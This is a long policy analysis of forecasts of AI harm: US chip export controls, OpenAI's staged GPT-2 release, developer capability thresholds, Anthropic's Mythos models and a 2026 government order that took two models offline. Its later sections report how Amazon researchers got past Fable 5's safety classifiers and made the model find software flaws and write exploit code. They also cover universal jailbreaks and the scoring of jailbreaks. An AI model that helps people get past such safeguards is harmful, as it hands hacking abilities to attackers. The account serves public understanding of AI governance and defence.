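BIS announced its first broad controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. It predicted that Chinese military and intelligence services would use advanced AI to plan operations faster, run autonomous weapons, jam enemy signals and monitor citizens. It also expected them to use the chips' computing power to design weapons, including nuclear ones. BIS thought even small numbers of advanced chips could help these services, so the controls covered civilian buyers in China too.

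Decent evidence supported some of this forecast. AI developers needed large numbers of advanced chips, and earlier in 2022 researchers at Georgetown University had identified 97 AI chips in the Chinese military's public purchase records, nearly all of them from American designers. It was much harder to predict how much the chips would improve China's forces, or whether that would ever lead to harm. On the scale from conjecture to injury, BIS had evidence of a demonstrated capability and of the military's desire for it, but the harm was still several steps away.

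BIS has changed the rules repeatedly since then.

| Date | What BIS did |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences to send the most advanced AI chips, and equipment for making them, to China |
| October 2023 | Changed the performance limits and covered more countries, as well as Chinese companies' branches abroad |
| December 2024 | Added high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and more chipmaking equipment |
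| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, with licences for chips worldwide and for the weights of some models |
| May 2025 | Announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| January 2026 | Agreed to consider selling China chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200 |
| November 2026 | Restricted chips for foreign data centres that rent a lot of computing power to Chinese companies |

Several of these changes responded to ways around the previous rule. The 2022 limits depended partly on how fast data moves between chips, so Nvidia sold China the H800, a version of its best chip with slower connections. The 2023 limits were based on processing power, and Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just below them. Chinese companies had also bought restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries. Such purchases have needed a licence since November 2023, as BIS reminded exporters in *Guidance Regarding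 Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

### The AI Diffusion Rule

A week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security tried to control the spread of advanced AI worldwide with its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which divided countries into three groups. Companies from 18 close allies could keep buying advanced chips fairly freely if they certified that they met certain conditions. China and other countries under arms embargoes stayed under the existing strict rules. Every other country got an allocation for 2025 to 2027 equal to about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Small orders did not count towards it, and companies that accepted strict security measures could buy more.

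The AI Diffusion Rule would also have created the first US export control on model weights. It covered models that had taken more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. A developer with 10,000 chips, each doing a thousand trillion calculations a second, would need nearly four months to do that many. BIS chose this measure because more computing power had generally produced more capable models, and because a developer can estimate it before training starts. But it measures danger only indirectly, and a developer who finds a more efficient training method can build an equally capable model below the threshold.

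BIS exempted models whose weights were already public, as well as closed models less powerful than the best public one. These exemptions were sensible because they reflected marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond that of models already available. BIS also left people free to use American models over the internet.

The assessments BIS cited for the rule support a warning, but BIS stated its forecast with more confidence than they justify, the same weakness as in Judge Warren's findings about the hydrogen bomb article. BIS cited US intelligence assessments that AI had "the potential" to help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction and to support cyberattacks, and a Homeland Security report that AI "may" lower the barriers to such weapons. But when BIS summarized government experts' conclusions, it wrote that as models improve they "will enable malicious actors" to do things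 that pose profound risks.

Nobody can say whether the rule would have worked, because companies never had to comply with it. BIS had set a compliance deadline of 15 May 2025, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with other countries, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025). The formal rescission took another 18 months. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes uncertainty in the meantime over which parts of the rule still applied.

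### Selling China better chips and renting it fewer

The H200, which BIS agreed to consider for China in January 2026, is a much better chip than the H20. It scores about 15,800 on BIS's measure of processing performance, more than three times the level at which the strictest controls begin. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved such chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The exporter must show that American customers will not wait longer for their orders, and may send China at most half as many chips of that model as it ships to customers in the US. An independent American laboratory must test each shipment.

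BIS justified the change by the need to keep the US ahead in AI, and did not argue that the Chinese military had become less likely to use the chips. Keeping the US ahead is a different aim from denying an army a capability. An official who wanted to protect America's lead might well sell China last year's chips, for the income and to keep Chinese customers from switching to Huawei, but one who believed that even small numbers of advanced chips were dangerous would not sell them.

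In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the controls again. Chinese companies had been renting time on restricted chips in other countries' data centres, which the earlier rules did not clearly prevent. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already provide such access have 90 days to get a licence. Software that recommends products or posts is exempt, because BIS did not think it posed the same threat.

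The predicted harms range from better weapons to cyberattacks and disinformation. BIS reasons that Chinese companies could use rented chips to train or run models that contribute to these harms. The threshold for "significant" is about 760 H200s. At full speed, that many chips would take over four years to do the 10²⁶ calculations in the AI Diffusion Rule. A data centre of that size is therefore small for training a leading model, but it could run one for many users.

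The new BIS rule attaches the licence to the chips, including chips already abroad if their owner starts using them for Chinese customers. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) is therefore wrong to describe the rule as treating remote access itself as an export. Attaching the licence to the chips lets BIS avoid the question of whether using a computer over the internet is an export. Mayer Brown notes that a bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS explicit power over remote access, which suggests that its existing power is uncertain.

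BIS also now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk that someone will pass them on to China. Companies operating there but headquartered in the US are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. A Singaporean company therefore faces a restriction because of what others in Singapore might do.

It is unusually hard to tell who made this decision. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen BIS issue a rule it had not written. The rule came the week after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that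 US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) reports that the resignation increased concern about Chinese companies renting chips in Southeast Asia. The rule took effect on 19 November, and the public has until 19 January 2027 to comment.

### Have the chip controls worked?

Many restricted chips have reached China despite the controls. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, has more recently estimated that restricted Nvidia chips totaling over 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI. If each chip uses about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling,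 that is about a million chips.

Even so, the controls have probably made computing power scarcer for Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. A few months later DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones. It had trained the underlying model on about 2,000 H800s, chips Nvidia had designed to fit the 2022 limits. Supporters of the controls can argue that BIS drew the first limits badly and has since corrected them, while critics can argue that scarcity led DeepSeek to use computing power more efficiently. Both arguments are plausible, and one company's success is not enough to show which effect is larger.

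Kapoor and Narayanan consider the chip controls a modest intervention, since countries often restrict sensitive exports, but they doubt that the controls do much to keep dangerous abilities from spreading. They estimate that publicly available AI is at most a few months behind the most advanced AI. This suggests that the controls can at most delay the spread, though it does not prove that they have failed, because nobody knows how small the gap would be without them.

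The value of a few months' delay depends on the forecast. If the fear is that criminals will use a new model to find flaws in hospital software, a few months may be enough to fix many of the flaws. BIS made a similar argument for the AI Diffusion Rule, saying it would leave time to understand each generation of models and develop safeguards before those models spread. Kapoor and Narayanan would put the main effort into those defences. But a few months is much less useful against the harm BIS predicted in 2022, a lasting improvement in China's military. There is no good public evidence on whether that military is weaker than it would have been without the controls.

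The costs are easier to see, although nobody has a reliable total. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in early 2025 after an is-informed letter stopped it from selling the H20 to China. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that a wider set of US export controls on Chinese companies had reduced the American suppliers' market value by about $130 billion. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the November 2026 rule. Some of that business may only move elsewhere, since SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may train models at home and run them abroad.

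Chipmakers cannot use Bernstein's argument, because a chip is not speech. Their best remedy has been lobbying. In July 2025, three months after the letter about the H20, Huang met President Trump, and the government agreed to let Nvidia sell the chip to China again. Officials published no new assessment of how the Chinese military might use it.

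## When developers hold back their own models

Nvidia limits its sales to China because the US government requires it to. AI developers have voluntarily restricted their own products based on forecasts they made themselves.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of fairly coherent text, but published only the smallest of its four versions. *How to Share Dangerous AI* reports that the company feared people would use the full version to generate convincing misinformation, and VentureBeat adds that OpenAI also worried about automated deepfakes. Nobody had used GPT-2 for either purpose, and OpenAI was extrapolating from the fact that larger versions wrote more coherently.

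*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) describes OpenAI's plan to release one size at a time and study the risks and benefits between releases. The first version had 124 million parameters, or weights. OpenAI released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November.

Researchers at four institutions tested the models in the meantime. In a Cornell study that OpenAI reported in August, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked out some of the GPT-2 articles, as a propagandist would. Cornell also had people rate the credibility of the three larger versions, which scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10 in order of size. The last step up in size raised the score so little that OpenAI became more willing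 to accept the added risk of releasing the full model.

Other results were less comforting. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda by adapting it themselves for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's output, but had said that a useful one might need to be at least 99.9% accurate. If a model wrote 1% of a million posts, and the detector also wrongly flagged 5% of the human ones, it would flag 9,500 machine-written posts and 49,500 human ones.

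In November OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", and acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. This was weak evidence about the full model, which the public did not yet have. Anyone has been able to download that model since then, and no one has documented a major disinformation campaign that relied on it, so OpenAI was probably too pessimistic about this model. OpenAI was closer to right about the technology in general. By the time Bengio and colleagues reviewed the evidence, AI-assisted fraud had well-documented victims, though the criminals had much better models.

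OpenAI could not have kept others from having a model like GPT-2 for long. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, and Nvidia had trained a version more than five times as large. Larger language models were already public when OpenAI released the last version. The company still kept to its schedule, to give other developers an example of a complete staged release.

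### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

OpenAI had no rule in 2019 for deciding when a model was too dangerous to publish. Several large developers have since written such rules, based on capability thresholds. A company first works out how a model might contribute to a disaster, for example by coaching someone through making a pathogen. It then defines the threshold as the ability that would make this possible, and tests each new model on proxy tasks because the real experiment would be unethical. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must add certain safeguards before releasing it.

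A risk threshold sets a limit on the harm itself. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a rule that a model may add no more than a set number of percentage points to the chance that cybercriminals do a certain amount of damage. The paper compares both kinds of threshold with compute thresholds, such as the 10²⁶ calculations in the AI Diffusion Rule.

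| Threshold | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | The EU's AI Act puts stricter duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations | Calculation is a very rough guide to danger |
| Capability | The model can significantly help someone with basic scientific training to make a biological weapon | The amount of harm also depends on who uses the model and what safeguards it has |
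| Risk | In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour | Nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably |

For example, suppose a company will accept a one in 1,000 chance per year that its model leads to a successful attack. It expects 20 people a year to try, and believes that a model with a certain ability would raise each person's chance of success by one in 1,000. The added risk is then about 2% a year, 20 times the limit. The company can therefore treat that ability as its capability threshold and require safeguards that stop at least 95% of the attempts. If 200 people a year were expected to try, the safeguards would have to stop 99.5%.

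A company that sets only a capability threshold has made these assumptions too, but nobody can see them. A company that sets a risk threshold must state how much danger it is willing to accept. It also has an incentive to produce low estimates, and the dispute over bird flu experiments showed how far apart two estimates can be even with accident records to start from. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help decide where to set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds.

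### Safeguards for a danger that nobody had demonstrated

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a set of protections it calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. These were meant for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had not determined whether Opus 4 could do this. But the model had clearly outperformed its predecessor on some of the tasks used to estimate this ability, including ones about acquiring viruses, and some outside testers told Anthropic that its behavior was different in kind from that of any model they had examined. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3.

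Customers could still buy the model. The main restriction was a second set of AI models that read each conversation and blocked a narrow range of dangerous material, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic mainly wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably get past all of a model's safeguards, and it paid outsiders to look for them. Vetted organisations could get exemptions for legitimate research. Anthropic also added security measures against theft of the weights, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems. Because the weights are a very large file, these limits would slow down a thief copying them and make the thief easier to catch.

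OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run programs for its user. The company treated the system as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, according to its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). It had no "definitive evidence" that the system met its threshold for that label, which was the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The label brought extra safeguards, including refusals and expert review of suspicious requests. Boaz Barak, who works at OpenAI, said publicly that releasing the system without such protections would have been "deeply irresponsible", according to Fortune (2025).

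Both companies had put the burden of proof on themselves, whereas in the Benzene case the regulator bore it. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in 2025, the company could release a model with ordinary protections only if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the threshold, so doubt about those abilities was a reason to add safeguards.

This is a mild form of the strong precautionary principle, and it makes sense when safeguards impose little burden. Suppose that leaving a dangerous model unprotected would do 100 times as much damage as needlessly protecting a harmless one. If the safeguards work, they are worth having whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds about 1%. Refusing to sell a harmless model would do much more damage than needlessly protecting it, so a refusal requires a higher probability of danger. The rule also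 gives a company a reason to improve its tests, because a better test might clear the model. If the company had to act only on proof of danger, it would have a reason to avoid testing for it.

But "cannot rule out" could describe a 40% chance or a 1% chance, and neither company published a figure. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* notes that the new system performed much like OpenAI's earlier model o3 on the company's tests. OpenAI had not treated o3 as High, so it is unclear why doubt led to a High classification in July but not in April. One possible reason is that an agent able to use the web and run programs might help a novice in ways the tests did not measure. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI in *Risky Business* for classifying the system as High without definitive evidence.

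Precautions of this kind also tend to stay in place. Anthropic said in 2025 that it might remove the protections if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold, but in 2026 it promised to maintain or improve them. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same High label in almost the same words, and its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) extended High safeguards to cybersecurity for a general-purpose model. Later models were more capable, so these decisions may well have been right. Still, the public can't tell whether the safeguards have prevented any attack, because the attack they are meant to prevent has never happened.

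### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic went further and declined to put a model, Claude Mythos Preview, on general sale. It reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Finding a flaw is the first part of an attack, so Anthropic also tested whether the model could exploit flaws in the Firefox browser. Mythos Preview produced a working exploit 181 times, compared with twice in several hundred attempts for the previous model.

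Anthropic gave selected defenders access to the model through a programme called Project Glasswing. The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorgan Chase, and about 40 other organisations that maintain important software also had access. They were to find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic said it wanted to release models this capable more widely once it had better safeguards.

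The forecast behind Glasswing was the best supported of the four. Anthropic had demonstrated the ability on real software, and criminals and governments are known to attack software, sometimes successfully. Anthropic had to guess how long its lead would last and how much the defenders would fix in that time. A flaw that Microsoft has repaired is still dangerous on a hospital computer that nobody has updated. The GPT-2 case suggests that a lead of this kind lasts months, which is useful only if the people with early access work fast.

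Anthropic did not control access to its models for long. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relays a CNBC report from July that the Trump administration was dictating which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which had a similar programme called Daybreak. The White House described participation as voluntary, but CNBC's two sources disagreed. A month earlier, the government had ordered two later Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline.

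### A threshold met by expectation

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic amended its S-1, the document that a US company files before selling shares to the public. In the amendment, it said that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated research in its safety policy. According to the passage quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" and not on what it had observed from current models.

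Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in its July version, gives two ways to meet this threshold. The first is met if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is met if Anthropic were to "observe or expect" AI progress at double the normal rate, with AI itself plausibly responsible for much of the increase and further acceleration likely. The normal rate is either the rate Anthropic would have expected without much help from AI or the fastest rate it had sustained without such help over at least three generations of models, whichever is faster.

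Doubling the rate of progress here means making two years' progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year a company uses three times as much computing power to train its models and its methods become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. At double the rate, the gain would be nine times nine, or 81-fold. A company whose researchers each get twice as much done may fall well short of that.

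Allowing for expectation is reasonable because test results show how good a model is months after researchers did the work that improved it. Anthropic admitted in its 2 November filing that it had noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. In August it had judged that the threshold was not met, but with less confidence than before, because models were nearing the maximum score on its most concrete tests, as the investor site Webull reported. The independent evaluator METR thought the August report understated the acceleration.

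Anthropic has changed its burden of proof since 2025 and now counts the research threshold as met only if it determines that one of the conditions holds. On 9 November it judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain. Under the rule it applied to Opus 4, that uncertainty would have been enough for Anthropic to treat the threshold as met. A day later, it determined that the threshold had been met under the other condition, based on a forecast.

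Very little changed as a result. Anthropic did not announce a pause, and told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications" and would report further. According to its policy, Anthropic's own plans for this threshold include:

- ambitious research projects on protecting its systems from the best-equipped attackers
- records of all critical AI development work, which AI searches for suspicious behaviour by staff or by other AI systems
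- systematic tests of whether its models have dangerous tendencies
- public reports on progress and findings, with outside review

Anthropic had already announced in April that the security projects were under way. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that at this threshold the company commits to pursue the relevant goals in its safety roadmap. Anthropic describes those goals as "not hard commitments". The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them on its own.

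Anthropic promises to delay development in only two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model past the threshold, it must delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all its competitors with models past the threshold can make such an argument, it must match their safety before continuing. In other cases, it says only that it would strongly consider pausing.

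Anthropic's reason is that a company that stops alone hands the lead to whoever is least careful. In June it had backed a pause, but only if several leading developers in several countries stopped under the same conditions, according to Fortune (2026). The argument against stopping alone has some force, but every leading developer can use it at every threshold, and if they all do, none will ever stop. A week after the threshold statement, Anthropic continued with its share sale. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offered about 801 million new shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees.

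### The right to refuse and the power to choose

A company normally needs no special authority to hold back its own product, and it does not have to give anyone a hearing. In that sense, a developer's decision to withhold a model is easier to justify than a government ban, because it does not stop anyone else from building the same thing.

A developer that holds back a model, as Anthropic did, also decides who gets to use it first. Glasswing's partners could repair their products months before their competitors could, and an organisation that Anthropic left out had no independent body to appeal to. Nobody outside the company had agreed to the criteria. When a government agency hands out something this valuable, the law usually requires it to give reasons. But moving the choice to the White House does not solve the problem if officials also decide without published rules.

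A developer's right to release a model is harder to defend than its right to withhold one, because release exposes people to a risk they never accepted. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators are the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy normally make the final decision. If their main reason for going ahead is that competitors' models are just as dangerous, they also need approval from the board and from a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company.

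A company can also rewrite a promise that has become burdensome, whereas OSHA could not rewrite its statute after losing the Benzene case. Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It then replaced that rule with the present policy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that this broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might do so if competitors did not make similar commitments. That is true, but it also means the earlier promise bound Anthropic less than many people thought.

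### Are the warnings marketing?

A developer that calls its model too dangerous to release is also telling customers and investors that the model is extremely powerful. Critics have said so since GPT-2. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points to the order of events in 2026, when Anthropic raised money at a higher valuation than OpenAI's, filed to go public and then warned that the technology might be getting too dangerous to keep building. Fear of AI might also lead to rules that only large companies can afford to follow.

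One reply is that holding back a model costs money. Anthropic gave up sales of Mythos Preview to most of its customers while its competitors kept selling. In 2025 both companies released their products anyway, so the costs were smaller, and the November statement cost almost nothing.

Developers also have strong reasons to reassure people, since they cannot sell a product that regulators or customers consider too dangerous. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the original filing downplayed the danger and mentioned existential risk only briefly. He also reads it as a plan to use AI to speed up AI research, which Anthropic says it needs to keep up with its rivals. Investors may therefore see the news that AI will soon double the company's progress more as a promise than a warning. Yet Zinner found no separate announcement of this forecast in Anthropic's newsroom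 or on its policy page, which is odd if the aim was publicity. A company preparing a share sale also has a legal motive for such a statement, because US law lets investors sue if the prospectus leaves out something important.

Forecasts of low risk deserve at least as much suspicion as forecasts of harm. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's report did not adequately support this conclusion. To its credit, Anthropic had given METR, an outside evaluator, non-public material for the review, but METR had no power to make the company change course.

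A company's motives cannot show whether its forecast is right. The makers of leaded petrol had an obvious interest in denying the danger, but the court still had to look at the blood studies. It is more useful to ask what outsiders can check. Other groups could build their own GPT-2 and see what it did. A browser's maintainers can confirm that a flaw Mythos Preview found is real. The 2025 decisions are harder to check, partly because Anthropic kept its detailed attack scenarios secret to avoid encouraging anyone. *ChatGPT Agent* calls OpenAI's security standard so vague that a claim to have met it would be "basically unfalsifiable from the outside".

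The November statement is the hardest for outsiders to check. Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when. METR saw some of the company's forecasts for future models, but Anthropic did not let METR publish them, saying they could help other developers speed up.

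## The US order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not quickly tell which of its customers were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The US had never before used export controls to pull a commercial AI product off the market, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Officials did not publicly point to any attack in which someone had used either model. They based the order on a forecast and issued it within a day of hearing about the evidence.

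### From launch to shutdown

Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order telling agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers could let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners got them. According to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), nothing in that section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Although this appears to rule out licensing for AI models, it applies only to the section on new models. Another section preserves the powers that agencies already have by law, including Commerce's power over exports, so Commerce did not breach the order when it demanded a licence.

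On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its early-access programme for defenders. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that someone who got slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous.

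The US government had helped test those safeguards before the launch. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had also approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). A source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said only that Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and nobody had objected.

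On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials to report that its researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

Accounts of that Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat, and was told nothing more about the threat. Both could be true if the call was an ultimatum after the talks failed.

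Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It was an is-informed letter, the kind that BIS usually sends to chip companies. Anthropic now needed a licence to export the models anywhere or to let any foreign national use them, including its own foreign staff in the US. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5. The order also cut off the UK's AI Security Institute, which was still testing the models.

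### What Amazon found and what officials feared

Amazon's researchers had found a prompting method that got past Fable 5's classifiers, and the model then identified several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Security teams often write such code to understand and fix flaws.

Lutnick wrote in his letter that officials feared military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models.

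| Claim | Public evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Users could get past some of Fable 5's safeguards | Amazon's report, which Anthropic accepted as accurate on this point | Demonstrated |
| Fable 5 then found flaws and showed how to exploit one | The same report | Demonstrated |
| The bypass gave users abilities that other public models lacked | Officials' descriptions of the danger, against Anthropic's tests | Disputed |
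| A group linked to China had already used Mythos | An anonymous source | Suspected |
| Foreign military intelligence would use the models | Lutnick's letter, which did not say how | Forecast |

The suspicion about China comes from a Semafor report, which Tom's Hardware relayed in *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos when they discussed the bypass, and that Anthropic blocks use of its products from inside China. But unauthorized users had gained access to the earlier, restricted Mythos model in April, so the worry had some basis.

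David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar and by then co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, gave the fullest public version of the government's case on 13 June. He said his account was what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government. According to Sacks, a partner trusted by both sides had broken the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from Mythos. Officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and he refused. Sacks considered any bypass that let someone operate a cyberweapon serious. He said the administration had acted reluctantly and wanted to lift the controls once Anthropic fixed the bypass. He also accused Anthropic of inconsistency, since it had lobbied the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon.

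There is a reasonable argument for the order. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model underneath, so only the safeguards keep Mythos's abilities from the public. If Amazon found one hole in them within three days of the launch, others probably existed. Anthropic itself expected someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. A foreign intelligence service that found one first would have no reason to report it.

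Anthropic answered that Amazon had found very little. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the flaws it had seen in a demonstration of the bypass as minor, simple and already known. Over the next two weeks, the company gave the same tasks to other models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model the company tested, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of how to exploit the one flaw.

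If those results are right, what Amazon found added almost no risk. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the tests. Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who also thought the government's response was disproportionate. She said the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask.

Anthropic's tests do not show whether Fable 5 had weaknesses that nobody had found yet. The best evidence on this is that testers had spent thousands of hours on the model without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic could also switch Fable 5 off within hours, which made it less dangerous to wait for stronger evidence.

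Many security experts sided with Anthropic. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the order. News reports gave different numbers of signatories because people kept signing. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) counted over 40 on the evening of Sunday 14 June, Reuters reported more than 80, and SC Media counted 126 a little later. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) gave the highest figure, nearly 150, on 16 June. Some later accounts still give the figure as 80.

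The signatories argued that models of the Mythos class were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the order would hurt defenders more than attackers. SC Media also quotes two critics of the letter. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security company, said it contradicted itself, and the security veteran Davi Ottenheimer accused some signatories of playing down abilities they had earlier called a threat. The letter also conflicts with Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws more effectively than any other model. But Anthropic and the signatories agreed that Amazon's bypass had not unlocked anything special, and the case for an emergency order depended heavily on whether it had.

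### How the order ended

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the shutdown. On 26 June Lutnick partly relented and let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of organisations and to the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A source told Reuters that the list had more than 100 companies and institutions, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, stayed offline.

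Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists the three commitments that Lutnick attributed to Anthropic: to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the licence requirement back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but he did not define either condition.

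Anthropic published more detail about its commitments. It promised to give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks, and reserve computing power for government testing. It also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It wrongly blocks more harmless programming requests, however, which supports Moussouris's warning that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders.

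This outcome fits the stated forecast poorly. The only technical fix Anthropic announced was a filter against one technique. If officials believed that Chinese or Russian spies would exploit the model's abilities in general, blocking one technique would remove only a small part of the danger. The promise to report malicious activity might help more, and officials may have received assurances that neither side made public. But the settlement looks more like a response to the bypass Sacks described than to the risk Lutnick gave as his legal reason.

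Later events also do not settle whether the forecast was right. Fable 5 was offline for most of its first three weeks and came back with stronger filters, so an absence of known attacks by foreign spies would be weak evidence either way.

Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to score jailbreaks. Their draft has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
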